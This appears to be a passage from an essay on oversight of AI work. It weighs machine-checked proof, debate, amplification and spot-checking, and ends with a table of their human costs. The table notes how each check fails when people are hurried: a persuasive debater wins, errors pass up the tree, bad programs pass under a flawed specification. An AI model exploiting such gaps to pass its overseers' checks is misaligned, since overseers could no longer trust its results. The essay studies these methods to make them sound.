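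Critics raise three objections to machine-checked proof. The first is that people still have to get the definitions right. In 1750 Euler stated that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0 and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took another century to find a definition that excludes such shapes. The second objection is that the checker is software, and a single flaw in it or in a shared library could spread to everything built on top. The third is that verification gives people only one bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and no ideas they can use elsewhere.

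The first objection is right, as the audits in mathematics show. But failed proofs about the xv6 kernel were more useful than DeMillo and Lipton predict. They expect that if a definition is wrong, the prover will report failure without helping people find the cause. The proof about one xv6 function failed because it could not show that the function had the right to change a certain value. Kaashoek and Zeldovich looked at the code and saw that it changed the value without first taking the lock that protects it. They found several of the kernel's 11 bugs this way.

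The second objection is weaker. DeMillo and Lipton include the language model among the things a reader has to trust, but the kernel checks the finished proof no matter what wrote it. Independent kernels reduce the remaining risk but can't remove it.

A hospital that only has to accept or reject a program needs a yes or no answer, whereas the third objection holds only if the purpose of a proof is understanding. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share, understand and gain insight from, so the AI's work on the Riemann hypothesis doesn't qualify. This definition doesn't make the hypothesis any less certain, though mathematicians may have good reasons to use the word this way.

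Readers can also take years to understand the proof, because nobody has to wait for them before relying on the result. Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had used AI to write a 265-page draft guide to the proof. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical terms, which it does not prove.

The people who can audit a definition mostly learned how by reading proofs and programs closely. If AI writes these and nobody has time to read them, fewer people may learn to audit definitions.

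### Costs, skills and haste

The table uses the examples above and, for spot-checks, the earlier example of a result that changes only if more than 1% of the judgments are wrong. The last column is a prediction based on how each method works, not a measurement.

| Method | Human work to set up | Human work per answer | Skill required | If people are hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Writing and auditing the specification, which can take weeks if the library lacks definitions | Almost none under the same specification; a new audit for a new theorem | Knowing both the subject and the formal language | They miss a gap, and bad programs pass with valid proofs |
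| Debate | Measuring how often the judge is wrong | One small judgment in the ideal case; hundreds or more if debates have to be repeated | Judging a narrow point without being swayed by style | The more persuasive debater wins |
| Amplification | Thousands of demonstrated splits, even for puzzles | About 102 hours with people throughout; little with a trained model, apart from checks | Splitting questions well | Mistakes pass up the tree or into the trained model |
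| One AI with spot-checks | Working out how many wrong judgments the result can withstand | 459 judgments for a 99% chance of catching a false result | Whatever the judgments need, such as nursing experience | Careless disagreement rejects honest work, and careless agreement lets false results through |
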